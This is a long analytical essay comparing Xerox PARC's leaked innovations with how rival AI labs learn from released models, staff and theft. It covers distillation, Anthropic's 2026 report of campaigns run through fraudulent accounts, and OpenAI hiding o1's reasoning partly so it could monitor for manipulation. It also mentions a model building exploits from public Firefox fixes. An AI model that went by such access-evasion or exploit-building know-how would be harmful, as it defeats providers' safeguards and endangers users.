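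Apple's Lisa failed even though Apple had seen Smalltalk, studied the Star and hired people from PARC. The Computer History Museum blames the Lisa's high price and poor performance, not its features. Xerox and Apple had both sold expensive computers with graphical interfaces to businesses in the early 1980s, and neither found enough buyers. Knowing about PARC's work was not enough to make money from it. Apple succeeded on its second attempt, with a cheaper machine that was open to other companies' software.

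### What winning would have taken

Jobs later claimed that Xerox could have been as big as IBM, Microsoft and Xerox combined. Boyd, an engineer at the University of Houston, thought this possible but unlikely, because Xerox's business was copying documents. To have a chance, Xerox would have needed a much cheaper computer within a few years of rejecting the Alto in 1976. It would also have had to find shops to sell the computer and invite outside programmers to write software for it, and turning Apple away would not have helped with any of this.

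The economist David Teece gave the general explanation in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986). To profit from an idea, an inventor usually needs what Teece called complementary assets, such as manufacturing, distribution and customer support. If rivals can easily imitate the idea, the profit tends to go to whoever controls these assets. Computing power is one such asset for a frontier AI developer.

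In 1980 Apple had the assets it needed to sell personal computers. About 800 independent stores sold its machines in the United States and Canada, and some 100 independent companies supplied programs. Xerox had salespeople and technicians who visited large corporations, and the means to finance those customers' purchases. These assets were valuable, but they suited a different product. Apple saw that its own assets might not suit more expensive computers, and warned in its prospectus that it might have to hire a direct sales force to sell them, at significant cost.

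Xerox's strengths came from its first great success, the 914 copier of 1959. The machine cost about $2,000 to make, when most office copiers sold for $300, and a consulting firm concluded that it had no future in offices. Xerox, then a small company named Haloid, leased it for $95 a month, which included 2,000 copies, and charged four cents for each further copy. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom report that customers made about 2,000 copies a day. Over 20 working days that comes to 40,000 copies, 38,000 of them at four cents, so each machine brought in about $1,600 a month and covered its manufacturing cost in less than two months. For years afterwards, Xerox's managers judged new products by how many pages they would print, and a Star printed none.

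The laser printer fitted this business well. Gary Starkweather's design used a spinning, many-sided mirror to sweep a laser beam across a copier's light-sensitive drum while a computer switched the beam on and off to draw the page. Sproull and Whitted, in *Gary K. Starkweather*, describe early versions that sat on top of gutted copiers. For the first commercial model, the 9700, Xerox adapted a copier that already handled two pages a second. The 9700 went on sale in 1977, weighed more than a ton and cost $295,000, according to Hagerty (2020), in *Gary Starkweather Invented a Laser Printer at Xerox*, and it came to earn more than $1 billion a year in revenue. By comparison, Xerox's whole stake in Apple was worth $17.6 million when Apple went public, although the printer figure is revenue, not profit.

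So the common verdict is wrong about PARC as a whole. Xerox made a great deal of money from the laser printer, the one famous PARC invention that its existing customers wanted and its existing staff could sell and repair, but it did not keep the market. Computer History Museum's *Laser Printers* notes that IBM got a laser printer to customers first. Hewlett-Packard later sold more than 250,000 of a much cheaper model in a year. Xerox did well with printers that cost as much as a house but badly with desktop models, and roughly the same thing happened to it in copiers.

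### The companies that left PARC

Some researchers left Xerox to start companies that tried other ways of selling PARC's technology, which makes those companies something close to an experiment. Xerox's laboratories produced 35 such companies over about 20 years, starting in 1979. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom studied six of them in detail.

| Company | What it took from PARC | How it sold it | What happened |
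|---|---|---|---|
| 3Com | Ethernet | Network cards for IBM PCs, through independent dealers | Worth about $17 billion in June 2000 |
| Adobe | Software that describes a page to a printer | Licences to makers of computers and printers | Worth more than $15 billion in June 2000 |
| SynOptics | Faster Ethernet | Equipment that ran on customers' existing IBM wiring, through dealers | Succeeded |
| Documentum | Document management | Software for customers' existing computers, at first through Xerox's sales force | Worth $323 million on its first day of trading in 1996 |
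| Metaphor | Graphical searching of company databases | Complete systems with its own hardware and sales force | IBM bought it in 1991 for less than investors had put in |
| LiveWorks | Electronic whiteboards | Expensive equipment, through Xerox's sales force | Closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions of dollars |

Xerox was worth about $13 billion in June 2000, less than either 3Com or Adobe. That was a few months after the peak of the dot-com boom, so the comparison overstates the relative value of the younger companies.

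Adobe's founders, John Warnock and Charles Geschke, had spent over a year trying to persuade Xerox to let other companies use Interpress, its language for describing pages. The head of the printing division could not see how Xerox would make money by giving it away. Warnock and Geschke left in 1983 with a plan much like Xerox's, to sell complete publishing systems, including the hardware. Jobs told them he didn't want their hardware and asked to buy the software. They refused, so he came back and asked for a licence, which Geschke said was how Adobe's business plan formed. Jobs had again seen what to do with something from PARC, this time without a demonstration arranged by Xerox's management.

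Xerox was far more generous with Ethernet. It licensed its four strong Ethernet patents to Bob Metcalfe, 3Com's founder, for a single payment of $1,000. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom explain that Xerox wanted its printers and workstations to connect to the many Digital Equipment Corporation computers it used, and needed Digital's help. Xerox, Digital and Intel then made Ethernet a standard open to everyone. By contrast, Xerox kept most of the technologies underneath the Star to itself for fear of losing its advantage, and the Star's designers later wrote that other companies' alternatives became the standards instead. Secrecy seems to have hurt Xerox at least as much as openness did.

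The six companies were chosen to illustrate different approaches, so four successes out of six doesn't show the usual success rate. *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies* (Chesbrough, 2003) covers all 35 spin-offs. Companies performed worse if Xerox initially held a larger stake or a Xerox insider was chief executive, and better if more venture capitalists sat on the board. Chesbrough blames Xerox's way of managing the companies, which led them to look for customers close to its own business. Alternatively, venture capitalists may have picked the better companies. Documentum succeeded even though Xerox owned more than 30% of it. That stake was worth about $100 million on the first day of trading, nearly six times what Xerox's Apple shares fetched at the offer price.

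### Why Apple understood what it saw

The right shops would not have helped Apple if its engineers had missed the point of the demonstration. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that a company can recognise and use outside knowledge only if it already knows a good deal about the subject. Research therefore produces a company's own inventions and also teaches its staff enough to understand other people's.

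Bill Atkinson, who arrived with questions about Smalltalk, got more from the same hour and a half at PARC than Jobs, who barely noticed anything beyond the graphical interface.

Parts of Xerox were less able to absorb PARC's work than Apple was. The company split the Star's development between Palo Alto, where most of the design was done, and El Segundo in Southern California, where most of the programming was done. Johnson and colleagues came to think this was a mistake, more because the two groups did not share a background in PARC's style of computing than because of the distance. The programmers did not benefit from much of what PARC had already tried.

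Statistical evidence on absorptive capacity also supports this, though only indirectly. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how long ideas take to spread through the American economy. The most common delay between one company's science and another's use of it was 3.3 years, and for technology it was 4.8 years. According to a summary by SSTI, a science-policy organisation, the speed for science varied by a factor of two between industries, partly because of how much research the firms did. Citations lag behind learning, since engineers may use an idea long before they publish anything that mentions it.

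### Could Xerox have charged more?

Even if Xerox was never likely to build the successful product itself, the company that did might still have paid it properly. Selling information is hard because a buyer does not know what it is worth until he has it, and by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost" (Arrow, 1962, *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*). Economists call this problem Arrow's paradox.

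Xerox avoided half of the problem by buying Apple shares before it gave the demonstrations, so Apple could not see the technology and then decline to deal. But nobody could set a sensible price that early, when Jobs did not yet know which technology he wanted. By one account, he also needed Jef Raskin to tell him that the first tour had left out PARC's best work. Even after a demonstration, a buyer may be unable to judge the technology without an expert's help.

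Arrow pointed out that the difficulty disappears if the seller keeps the right to control how the buyer uses the information. With that right, Xerox could have shown Apple everything and collected a royalty on each computer with overlapping windows. But it had no patent on the windows and, as far as anyone can tell, no promise from Apple. Its Apple shares were a good investment, but they were a very weak substitute for a royalty and gave Xerox almost no protection against a competitor. Xerox owned 1.6% of Apple, so if PARC's ideas had raised Apple's value by $100 million, Xerox would have gained $1.6 million.

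Arrow also wrote that an inventor who keeps information to himself may get little from it, "since he may not be able to exploit it as effectively as others". That is a fair description of Xerox and the graphical interface. Selling access was a reasonable idea for such a company, but Xerox got the terms wrong.

### How long secrets last

Refusing Apple would have helped only for as long as PARC's work stayed secret, and industrial secrets do not usually last long. Using data from 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield (1985) found that, on average, rivals knew about a company's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and had detailed information about how it worked within about a year of its completion. By this measure, Xerox protected the Star rather well, since its former employees at Apple were still keeping quiet about the product five years after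 Xerox conceived it in 1975. Smalltalk and the Alto, however, had been on show for years.

A company that knows about a rival's product still needs time and money to bring its own version to market. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, reviews an earlier study of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. On average, imitating a product legally cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long. The times varied widely. For half of the products, imitation took either less than 40% of the original development time or longer than the original. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original development, often because the inventor had practical know-how that no patent described.

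Apple was faster than the average imitator. Xerox took about eight and a half years to get from the first work on the Alto to the Star, while Apple took a little over four, or about half as long, to get from the Lisa's first proposal to its announcement. The comparison is loose, because Apple was not simply copying and chip prices had fallen in the meantime, but it does suggest that the Lisa was not extraordinary for an imitation.

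Patents would have slowed Apple less than one might expect. Firms in the study estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%, and in electronics and machinery by only about 7%. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. A broad patent on overlapping windows might have been worth much more than the average one, but Xerox could not have counted on getting it.

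Since so much leaks, society usually gains more from research than the company that pays for it. Mansfield and his colleagues estimated the private and social returns on 17 industrial innovations, most of them fairly routine. The median innovation returned 25% a year to the company and 56% to society, including the gains to customers who got a better or cheaper product. One follow-up study of 20 innovations found a private return of 36% and a social return of 70%, and another study of 20 found 24% and 99%. Mansfield warned against basing policy on any one of these studies, though he found their agreement remarkable.

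In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated two effects that such estimates tend to combine. One company's research can help other companies by teaching them something, and hurt them by taking away their customers. The economists followed American firms from 1981 to 2001 and measured how similar each pair was in the technologies they patented and, separately, in the markets they sold to. Changes in tax breaks for research helped them distinguish cause from coincidence. They found that the teaching effect was much larger, and estimated that the return on research was 55% for society and 21% for the firm that did it.

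By 1980 Xerox and Apple were working on similar technology but had few customers in common, so Apple could learn a lot from PARC without taking much business from Xerox. Most of the benefit went to people who bought Macintoshes and, later, PCs running Windows. Xerox paid for research that was worth far more to the world than to Xerox, as companies with good laboratories often do.

### The visitors who built nothing

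All this concerns one demonstration, which people remember because Apple succeeded. Jim Sachs, who later helped design Apple's mouse, was among the thousands of others who saw the Alto. Stanford University quotes him recalling that "the cooler engineers got to look at the laser printer" while he was stuck with "this mouse thing". Almost none of the rest are known to have done anything with what they saw. Very few visitors got to see how the system worked, as Jobs's party did, and even for them there is no list of who came and what they went on to build.

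Without that list, nobody can say how risky it was for PARC to show its work. If Xerox gave a hundred detailed demonstrations and only one helped a competitor, Goldberg was right to object to Apple's visit, but applying her objection to every visitor would have been a poor policy. The risk could also have been higher than the histories suggest, because they would leave out companies that copied something from PARC and either kept quiet about it or went bankrupt.

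Mansfield's sample is more informative here because he chose products more or less at random from the recent output of large firms, instead of starting with a famous imitation. Of the 48 products, 14 had no imitators yet. PARC's inventions should also be assessed as a whole, including those that nobody copied. PARC's staff argued in their 2011 reply, as Xconomy reports, that a laboratory has to produce many failures to get a few successes. Lists of what Xerox missed seldom include the ideas that would have lost money for anyone who took them.

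## What can a rival learn from an AI model once it is released?

Apple's engineers had about an hour and a half with Smalltalk. When a frontier AI developer releases a model, a competitor's engineers can open an account and query it for as long as they pay. They see only the inputs and outputs, because the weights stay on the developer's computers unless it publishes them. But they can test whatever they like and record every answer.

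### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 would place among the top 500 students in the US in a qualifying round for the mathematics olympiad, and that it beat people with doctorates on a test of physics, biology and chemistry. Users could already ask models to show their working, but OpenAI had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to make that working more productive.

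Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a math problem with a known answer, and two are right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer none, the average score is 0.25. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the two right attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. The further an attempt's score is from the average, the larger the adjustment. Nobody has to show the model a good line of reasoning. If checking its arithmetic tends to lead to right answers, the model will learn to check it more often.

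This is roughly the method that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, described in January 2025 when it published R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. OpenAI had said that it trained o1 with reinforcement learning but had not explained how. Its announcement did show that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more of this training, and also rose when the model had longer to think. A rival deciding how to use scarce computing power may have found that more useful than the test scores. A laboratory that tries reinforcement learning on a small scale and gets poor results has to decide whether the idea is bad or the training was too short. OpenAI's results showed that longer training could work, which was a good reason to keep going. Bill Atkinson had kept working on overlapping windows for a similar reason, though he was mistaken in believing that PARC had already solved the problem.

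DeepSeek published its version of the trial-and-error method in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, seven months before o1 came out. R1's release only four months after o1 is therefore weak evidence that it was a copy. Like Apple with the Lisa, DeepSeek was already some way along when it saw what a competitor could do. It could still have learned from o1 how far the method would go.

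### The reasoning that OpenAI kept back

OpenAI did not let users read o1's raw reasoning. Programmers who built products on o1 paid for all of that reasoning without seeing any of it, which Willison describes as frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation for hiding the reasoning from users, which gives safety as the first reason. OpenAI thought it might one day want to read the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating a user. That would work only if OpenAI did not train the model to make its thoughts presentable, and it did not want to show customers the unedited result. It also listed "competitive advantage" among the factors it had weighed. Users saw a summary written by a model instead.

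OpenAI had a commercial reason to release its model's answers without the working. A rival that receives only the answer to a hard question can train its own model only on that answer. The full working, including the wrong turns and how the model detected them, would give the rival an example of how to reason through the problem. PARC's researchers had also tried to give a partial demonstration, but they couldn't show Smalltalk without its windows and menus. OpenAI could separate the answer from the working much more cleanly.

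OpenAI gained only a short time by keeping its models' reasoning private, because DeepSeek soon gave away something similar. DeepSeek's R1 displayed its reasoning in full, so from January 2025 anyone who wanted long worked solutions to train on could get them from it.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A rival that wants a better programming model might collect 100,000 programming tasks, send each one to a stronger model and save the replies. It would then run the programs it received, throw out those that failed and remove near-duplicates. Next, it would train its own model to predict the remaining replies, as it would with any other text. After testing the trained model, it would collect more replies for the kinds of task the model still got wrong.

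Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. They can do this better than outsiders because they can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next fragment of text. If the model gave one word 60% and another 35%, the developer can train the smaller model on both figures, while a customer normally sees only the word that came out.

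A model can learn effectively from another model's worked solutions. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek described training several smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. It found that this worked better for a small model than training it directly by trial and error. Finding a good line of reasoning takes many failed attempts, and a model that learns from finished solutions skips them.

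Factual knowledge transfers less well. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on replies from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Human raters were impressed at first because the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style, but the models had barely improved on subjects that the replies hardly covered. This is about what one would expect, since a model trained on a reply about the French Revolution can use its tone on any subject but learns facts only about the French Revolution.

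Distillation doesn't directly show a rival how the original model was trained. The rival needs a decent model of its own to start from, and staff who know which questions to ask and which replies to discard. Absorptive capacity, the prior knowledge that allowed Atkinson to learn more from PARC than Jobs did, is just as necessary for distillation.

### The accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic considers distillation itself legitimate, but it said the laboratories had broken its terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude.

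AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* divides Anthropic's total by laboratory:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What they concerned |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming by AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and their use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, tool use and programming |
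| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning |

DeepSeek is the most famous of the three, but on these figures it accounted for about 1% of the exchanges. The 800,000 examples in its own R1 paper are a rough guide to what such quantities can do. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges are about 16 times that number, and DeepSeek's 150,000 are less than a fifth of it. The comparison is loose because an exchange isn't the same as a usable training example. Still, MiniMax's exchanges, which were about programming, could plausibly improve a programming model a good deal. DeepSeek's might help with a particular skill but can hardly explain a whole frontier model.

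According to Just Security, an American law and policy journal, OpenAI made a similar accusation to the House Select Committee on China, saying that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Just Security concludes that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". If the accusations are accurate, that is right, but distillation could have contributed a tenth of the gains or most of them. Anthropic's figures count questions and answers, so they don't measure how much worse the Chinese models would have been without distillation.

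Where industry standard practice begins is also debatable, as Fortune (2026) noted in its report on Anthropic's accusation. AI developers trained their own models on enormous amounts of text that other people wrote, which puts them in something like Apple's position in 1989, when Xerox sued Apple over the same interface that Apple was suing Microsoft over.

Anthropic had protected itself better than Xerox in one respect. Its users accept terms of service before they see anything, while Xerox apparently never got a promise from Apple about how Apple could use PARC's ideas. Such terms are most useful against a company that signs up under its own name and has something to lose in court, and much less useful against people who open accounts under false names in another country.

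### Measuring the lag

If rivals learn a lot from released models, they should catch up quickly. Most attempts to measure this compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. Dborin's *Prediction* describes the usual method, which is to take the best open-weight model's score on a test and find when a closed model first reached it. If a closed model first scored 60 in May and the best open-weight model scores 60 in September, the open-weight model is four months behind.

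Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier range from three to ten months. *Open-weight models* collects work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the gap in general ability and cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results from the British government's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 tests, including eight whose questions are not public.

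| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in most of 2025 |
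| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The choice of test seems to matter at least as much as the date. Anyone can download the questions in a public test, so developers may train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. That would make open-weight models look closer to the frontier on public tests than on private ones. Distillation could have the same effect if rivals mostly collect answers to questions like those in well-known tests. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, the longer estimates of the lag are probably a better guide to an ability that nobody has prepared for.

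Open-weight models used to take longer to catch up with closed ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared models from different years by setting the best result of each period to 100 on each of four tests and averaging the scores. On this measure, open-weight models took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. By December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. The LessWrong post found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 the following month.

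A lag in months depends partly on how fast the field advances. In the example above, closed models gain ten points in four months. If they gained ten points in two months, an open-weight model with the same deficit would be two months behind. Epoch AI therefore also reports the gap in points on its index. The four-month lag it found corresponded to eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

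These calculations also count from the day a model is released, although its developer has had it for some time by then. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a large set of new results from an internal model. Competitors could see what such a model could do before they could use it. OpenAI's lead, counted from the day it first had the ability, was longer than any comparison of released models would suggest.

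A short lag is not good evidence of a leak. Mansfield found that imitators took, on average, about 70% of the original development time. At that pace, a rival that started from nothing when a model came out could match it in four months only if the original had taken less than six. It is much more likely that the rival started earlier, from the same published research, and had done most of the work before the model came out.

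### Two proofs on the same day

In the extreme case, the lag between rivals is a few hours. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question the computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. OpenAI published its own proof later that day. Internal models had found both proofs, and both companies supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called the result "for now" the year's most important in the study of how hard problems are to compute.

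The question is how many additions and multiplications certain formulas need. A square table of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below has determinant *ad − bc* and permanent *ad + bc*. For a larger table, each product multiplies one number from every row, with no two from the same column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. A table with ten rows has 3,628,800 such products. The minus signs make it possible to compute the determinant quickly, without working out every product. The two proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

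OpenAI probably did not copy Anthropic's result. It published more than five hours after Anthropic, according to WATTBA's *Ook OpenAI publiceert mogelijk bewijs voor VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a Dutch news report, so in principle it had time to read Anthropic's paper. But OpenAI's change log dates its result to 6 November, 17 days earlier. The log is the company's own record, so the proofs are better evidence. Each sets a minimum on the number of steps needed for a table with *n* rows, and Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) compares them. Anthropic's minimum grows roughly like 2 raised to the power (log *n*)^(4/3), and OpenAI's like 2 raised to the power (log *n*)^(5/4). OpenAI's is smaller, which makes it the weaker result, and a laboratory that had copied the stronger one would have had little reason to publish it.

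The work was not entirely separate, though. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar, while 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reported for China's *Science and Technology Daily* that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. WATTBA adds that OpenAI's manuscript credits one of its methods to a result Claude produced in October. OpenAI had therefore learned something from Anthropic openly, from a published paper. A proof reveals far more than other demonstrations do, since a reader who follows it has the whole method. Most likely, the two laboratories drew on shared methods, including some of Anthropic's, and finished without seeing each other's proofs.

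The timing is not especially surprising. If OpenAI's date is right, it had been holding a finished result for more than two weeks, and it may have published on 23 November because Anthropic just had, since a laboratory in that position loses credit with every day it waits. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) records that both companies announced on 26 October that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain logic puzzles. One company may have been responding to the other then too. Announcements on the same day are good evidence that two companies watch each other, but they show only roughly when each made the discovery.

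Researchers can also reach the same result at about the same time because they use the same AI model. On 23 July 2026 Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, submitted a paper proving a result in quantum cryptography, and Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai submitted another proving the same result. Ragavan had emailed the proof to a friend, who couldn't open it because he was in a meeting with his adviser, Ananth, about the other proof. Scientific American reports that both papers credited the core ideas to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released. *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used* puts the submissions three hours and 18 minutes apart and traces both to the same open problem. Neither side needed to know about the other's work, because both had put much the same question to the same model in the same month.

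A dispute in September 2026 raised the possibility that an AI company could learn from the work its rivals' researchers enter into its tools. OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hours earlier, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted an account of his progress with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. The two had worked on the problem for a year with the help of Claude and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. According to *anaguma's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them, because the sessions contained their drafts.

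Asking that question does not show that anything of the kind happened. Buckmaster and Alpöge were building on work that two other mathematicians had begun, and someone else could have done the same. But the worry is reasonable, because anyone who uses a rival's model for research has to type some of that research into it. Apple likewise told PARC's researchers about the Lisa when it came to see their work.

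### Computing power, users and faster research

The outline of trial-and-error training has been public since R1, but a rival that knows the method may still lack the computing power to use it. With 100,000 problems, 16 attempts at each and 5,000 fragments of text per attempt, the model has to write eight billion fragments to go through the problems once, before the training program has adjusted anything. Computing power is a complementary asset in David Teece's sense, like the stores that sold the Apple II. A rival with few chips must divide them between training its next model and answering its customers.

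This also helps to explain why distillation is attractive. A company that buys finished solutions from a competitor avoids the expense of the failed attempts, which the competitor has already paid for. Distillation can therefore make up for some of the computing power a laboratory lacks, although the laboratory still has to train and run its own model.

Developers also learn from how customers use a model, and rivals cannot see this feedback. When a programmer keeps one of the model's suggestions and deletes another, for example, the developer learns which was better. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests that training directly on such feedback may be the first technical area in which closed laboratories clearly pull ahead. He thinks the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability, because a laboratory needs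 revenue to attract further investment. He expects open-weight models to do well in repetitive work, where a buyer may not need the best model available.

AI may also be making imitation faster. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on the unprotected versions. A published fix shows roughly where a flaw was, but someone still has to work out how to exploit it. A model that can do this may also be able to work out how to imitate a competitor's work from a technical paper, or even from a few sentences in a product announcement.

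A rival can also use a released model as a research assistant, which Apple could not have done with the Alto when designing the Lisa. On the day of the VP ≠ VNP proofs, three computer scientists posted a faster method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, a problem researchers had struggled with for decades. In a passage Aaronson quotes, they wrote that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", and they named 6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model already on sale. If customers can get such help with network problems, a rival lab can presumably get some help with training AI.

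The leading developer gets the same help, usually from a stronger, unreleased model, and may have more chips to run it on. It is therefore unclear whether AI-assisted research favours leaders or followers. If it speeds up both equally, followers will be fewer months behind, even though the gap in ability is the same as before.

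## What reaches rival AI labs through staff, investors and theft?

Unlike customers who query a model, the developer's staff see its weights and the notes of the people who trained it. Some investors have a contractual right to both, and a thief can copy them.

Larry Tesler joined Apple within months of helping to demonstrate Smalltalk to the company, and AI laboratories often lose people with similar inside knowledge. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3, an early large language model, at OpenAI. In June 2025 TechCrunch reported that Meta had hired Trapit Bansal, who had helped develop OpenAI's o1. OpenAI could not stop someone who knew how it had trained o1 from taking another job, even though it could hide the model's raw reasoning from customers.

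### What a researcher may take along

AI researchers can lawfully take their skill to a new job, as Charles Simonyi did when he left Xerox. For example, a researcher who has learned to predict from the early hours of a training run that it will fail can use that skill at a competitor. But they can't lawfully take the old employer's code, data, internal reports or weights. This rule is easy to apply to files on a laptop but much harder to apply to what a researcher remembers, because an unpublished training method can be a trade secret even if nobody wrote it down.

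Knowledge of what failed is especially useful to a rival. Suppose a laboratory tests ten changes to its training method, spends $2 million of computing power on each, and finds that two work. Its next model will contain those two changes and no trace of the other eight. If a researcher who knows the results joins a rival that was planning the same ten tests, the rival could skip the eight that failed and save $16 million, along with the weeks they would have taken.

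The law on failed research is not entirely clear. According to the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for California's law and most other states', proof that a process does not work can be a trade secret. But a researcher can't forget such a result on request, and can reveal it just by saying "I wouldn't bother with that" in a meeting. The former employer will probably never find out. Apple's recruits from Xerox did something similar when they reacted to Bill Atkinson's designs without proposing any of their own.

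### California's ban on non-competes

Many employers use non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a rival for some time after they leave. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has refused to enforce most such agreements since 1872. Its courts also won't block an employee from taking a similar job on the grounds that they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets. An AI researcher there can therefore leave one laboratory and immediately join its closest competitor.

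The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule helped Silicon Valley overtake the computer industry around Boston, where employers could enforce non-competes. Each company lost some knowledge when people left but gained some from the people it hired. The two regions differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the rule mattered.

In Britain, employers can enforce a non-compete if a court considers it reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year while continuing to pay them. A year is longer than any of the estimated lags between open-weight models and the frontier, so a method that was secret when a researcher left may be common knowledge by the time the new job starts. The researcher's skills may fade a little over that year, but they will keep much more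 of their value than the secrets.

### xAI's lawsuits

A company that cannot stop employees from leaving can still sue over trade secrets they take. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies are suing more often because they compete fiercely for engineers and have few other legal protections for their technology.

xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok chatbot, brought two of the first major cases. In one, it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had planned to join OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that xAI accused Li of stealing its "entire code base". At a hearing on 2 September 2025, Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a restraining order but worried that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself, since he also faced a possible criminal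 case.

Judge Rita Lin signed the order that day. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to return xAI's confidential information and hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that experts could find and delete any copies. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, and from discussing the subject with OpenAI's staff, until xAI confirmed that the files were gone.

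The order temporarily had the effect of a non-compete agreement in a state that bans such agreements. But it depended on Li having the files, and he would be free to use his skills at OpenAI once he no longer had them. Lin found enough evidence to restrain Li until a further hearing in October, which requires much less evidence than proving that he had stolen anything.

xAI's second suit, filed later in September 2025, was against OpenAI itself. It pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, and alleged that former staff had taken confidential information, including source code for Grok. Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, in a passage quoted by the Daily Journal. She thought xAI might have a claim against a couple of the former employees, but it had sued only OpenAI.

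Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), xAI asked for six months to investigate, but she refused on the grounds that it should have investigated before suing. The revised complaint relied partly on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good. She found that xAI had not shown that Li revealed any secrets in the presentation or that OpenAI had induced him to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

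Lin dismissed the case before hearing the evidence, because she decided that xAI's allegations would not amount to wrongdoing by OpenAI even if they were true. Her ruling therefore does not establish that xAI kept all its secrets. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, she considered questions about past projects a "routine" part of hiring, and held that asking a new employee to talk about previous work is not the same as encouraging theft. The ruling matters to every laboratory that hires from a rival, since a great deal of know-how can pass between companies in such conversations.

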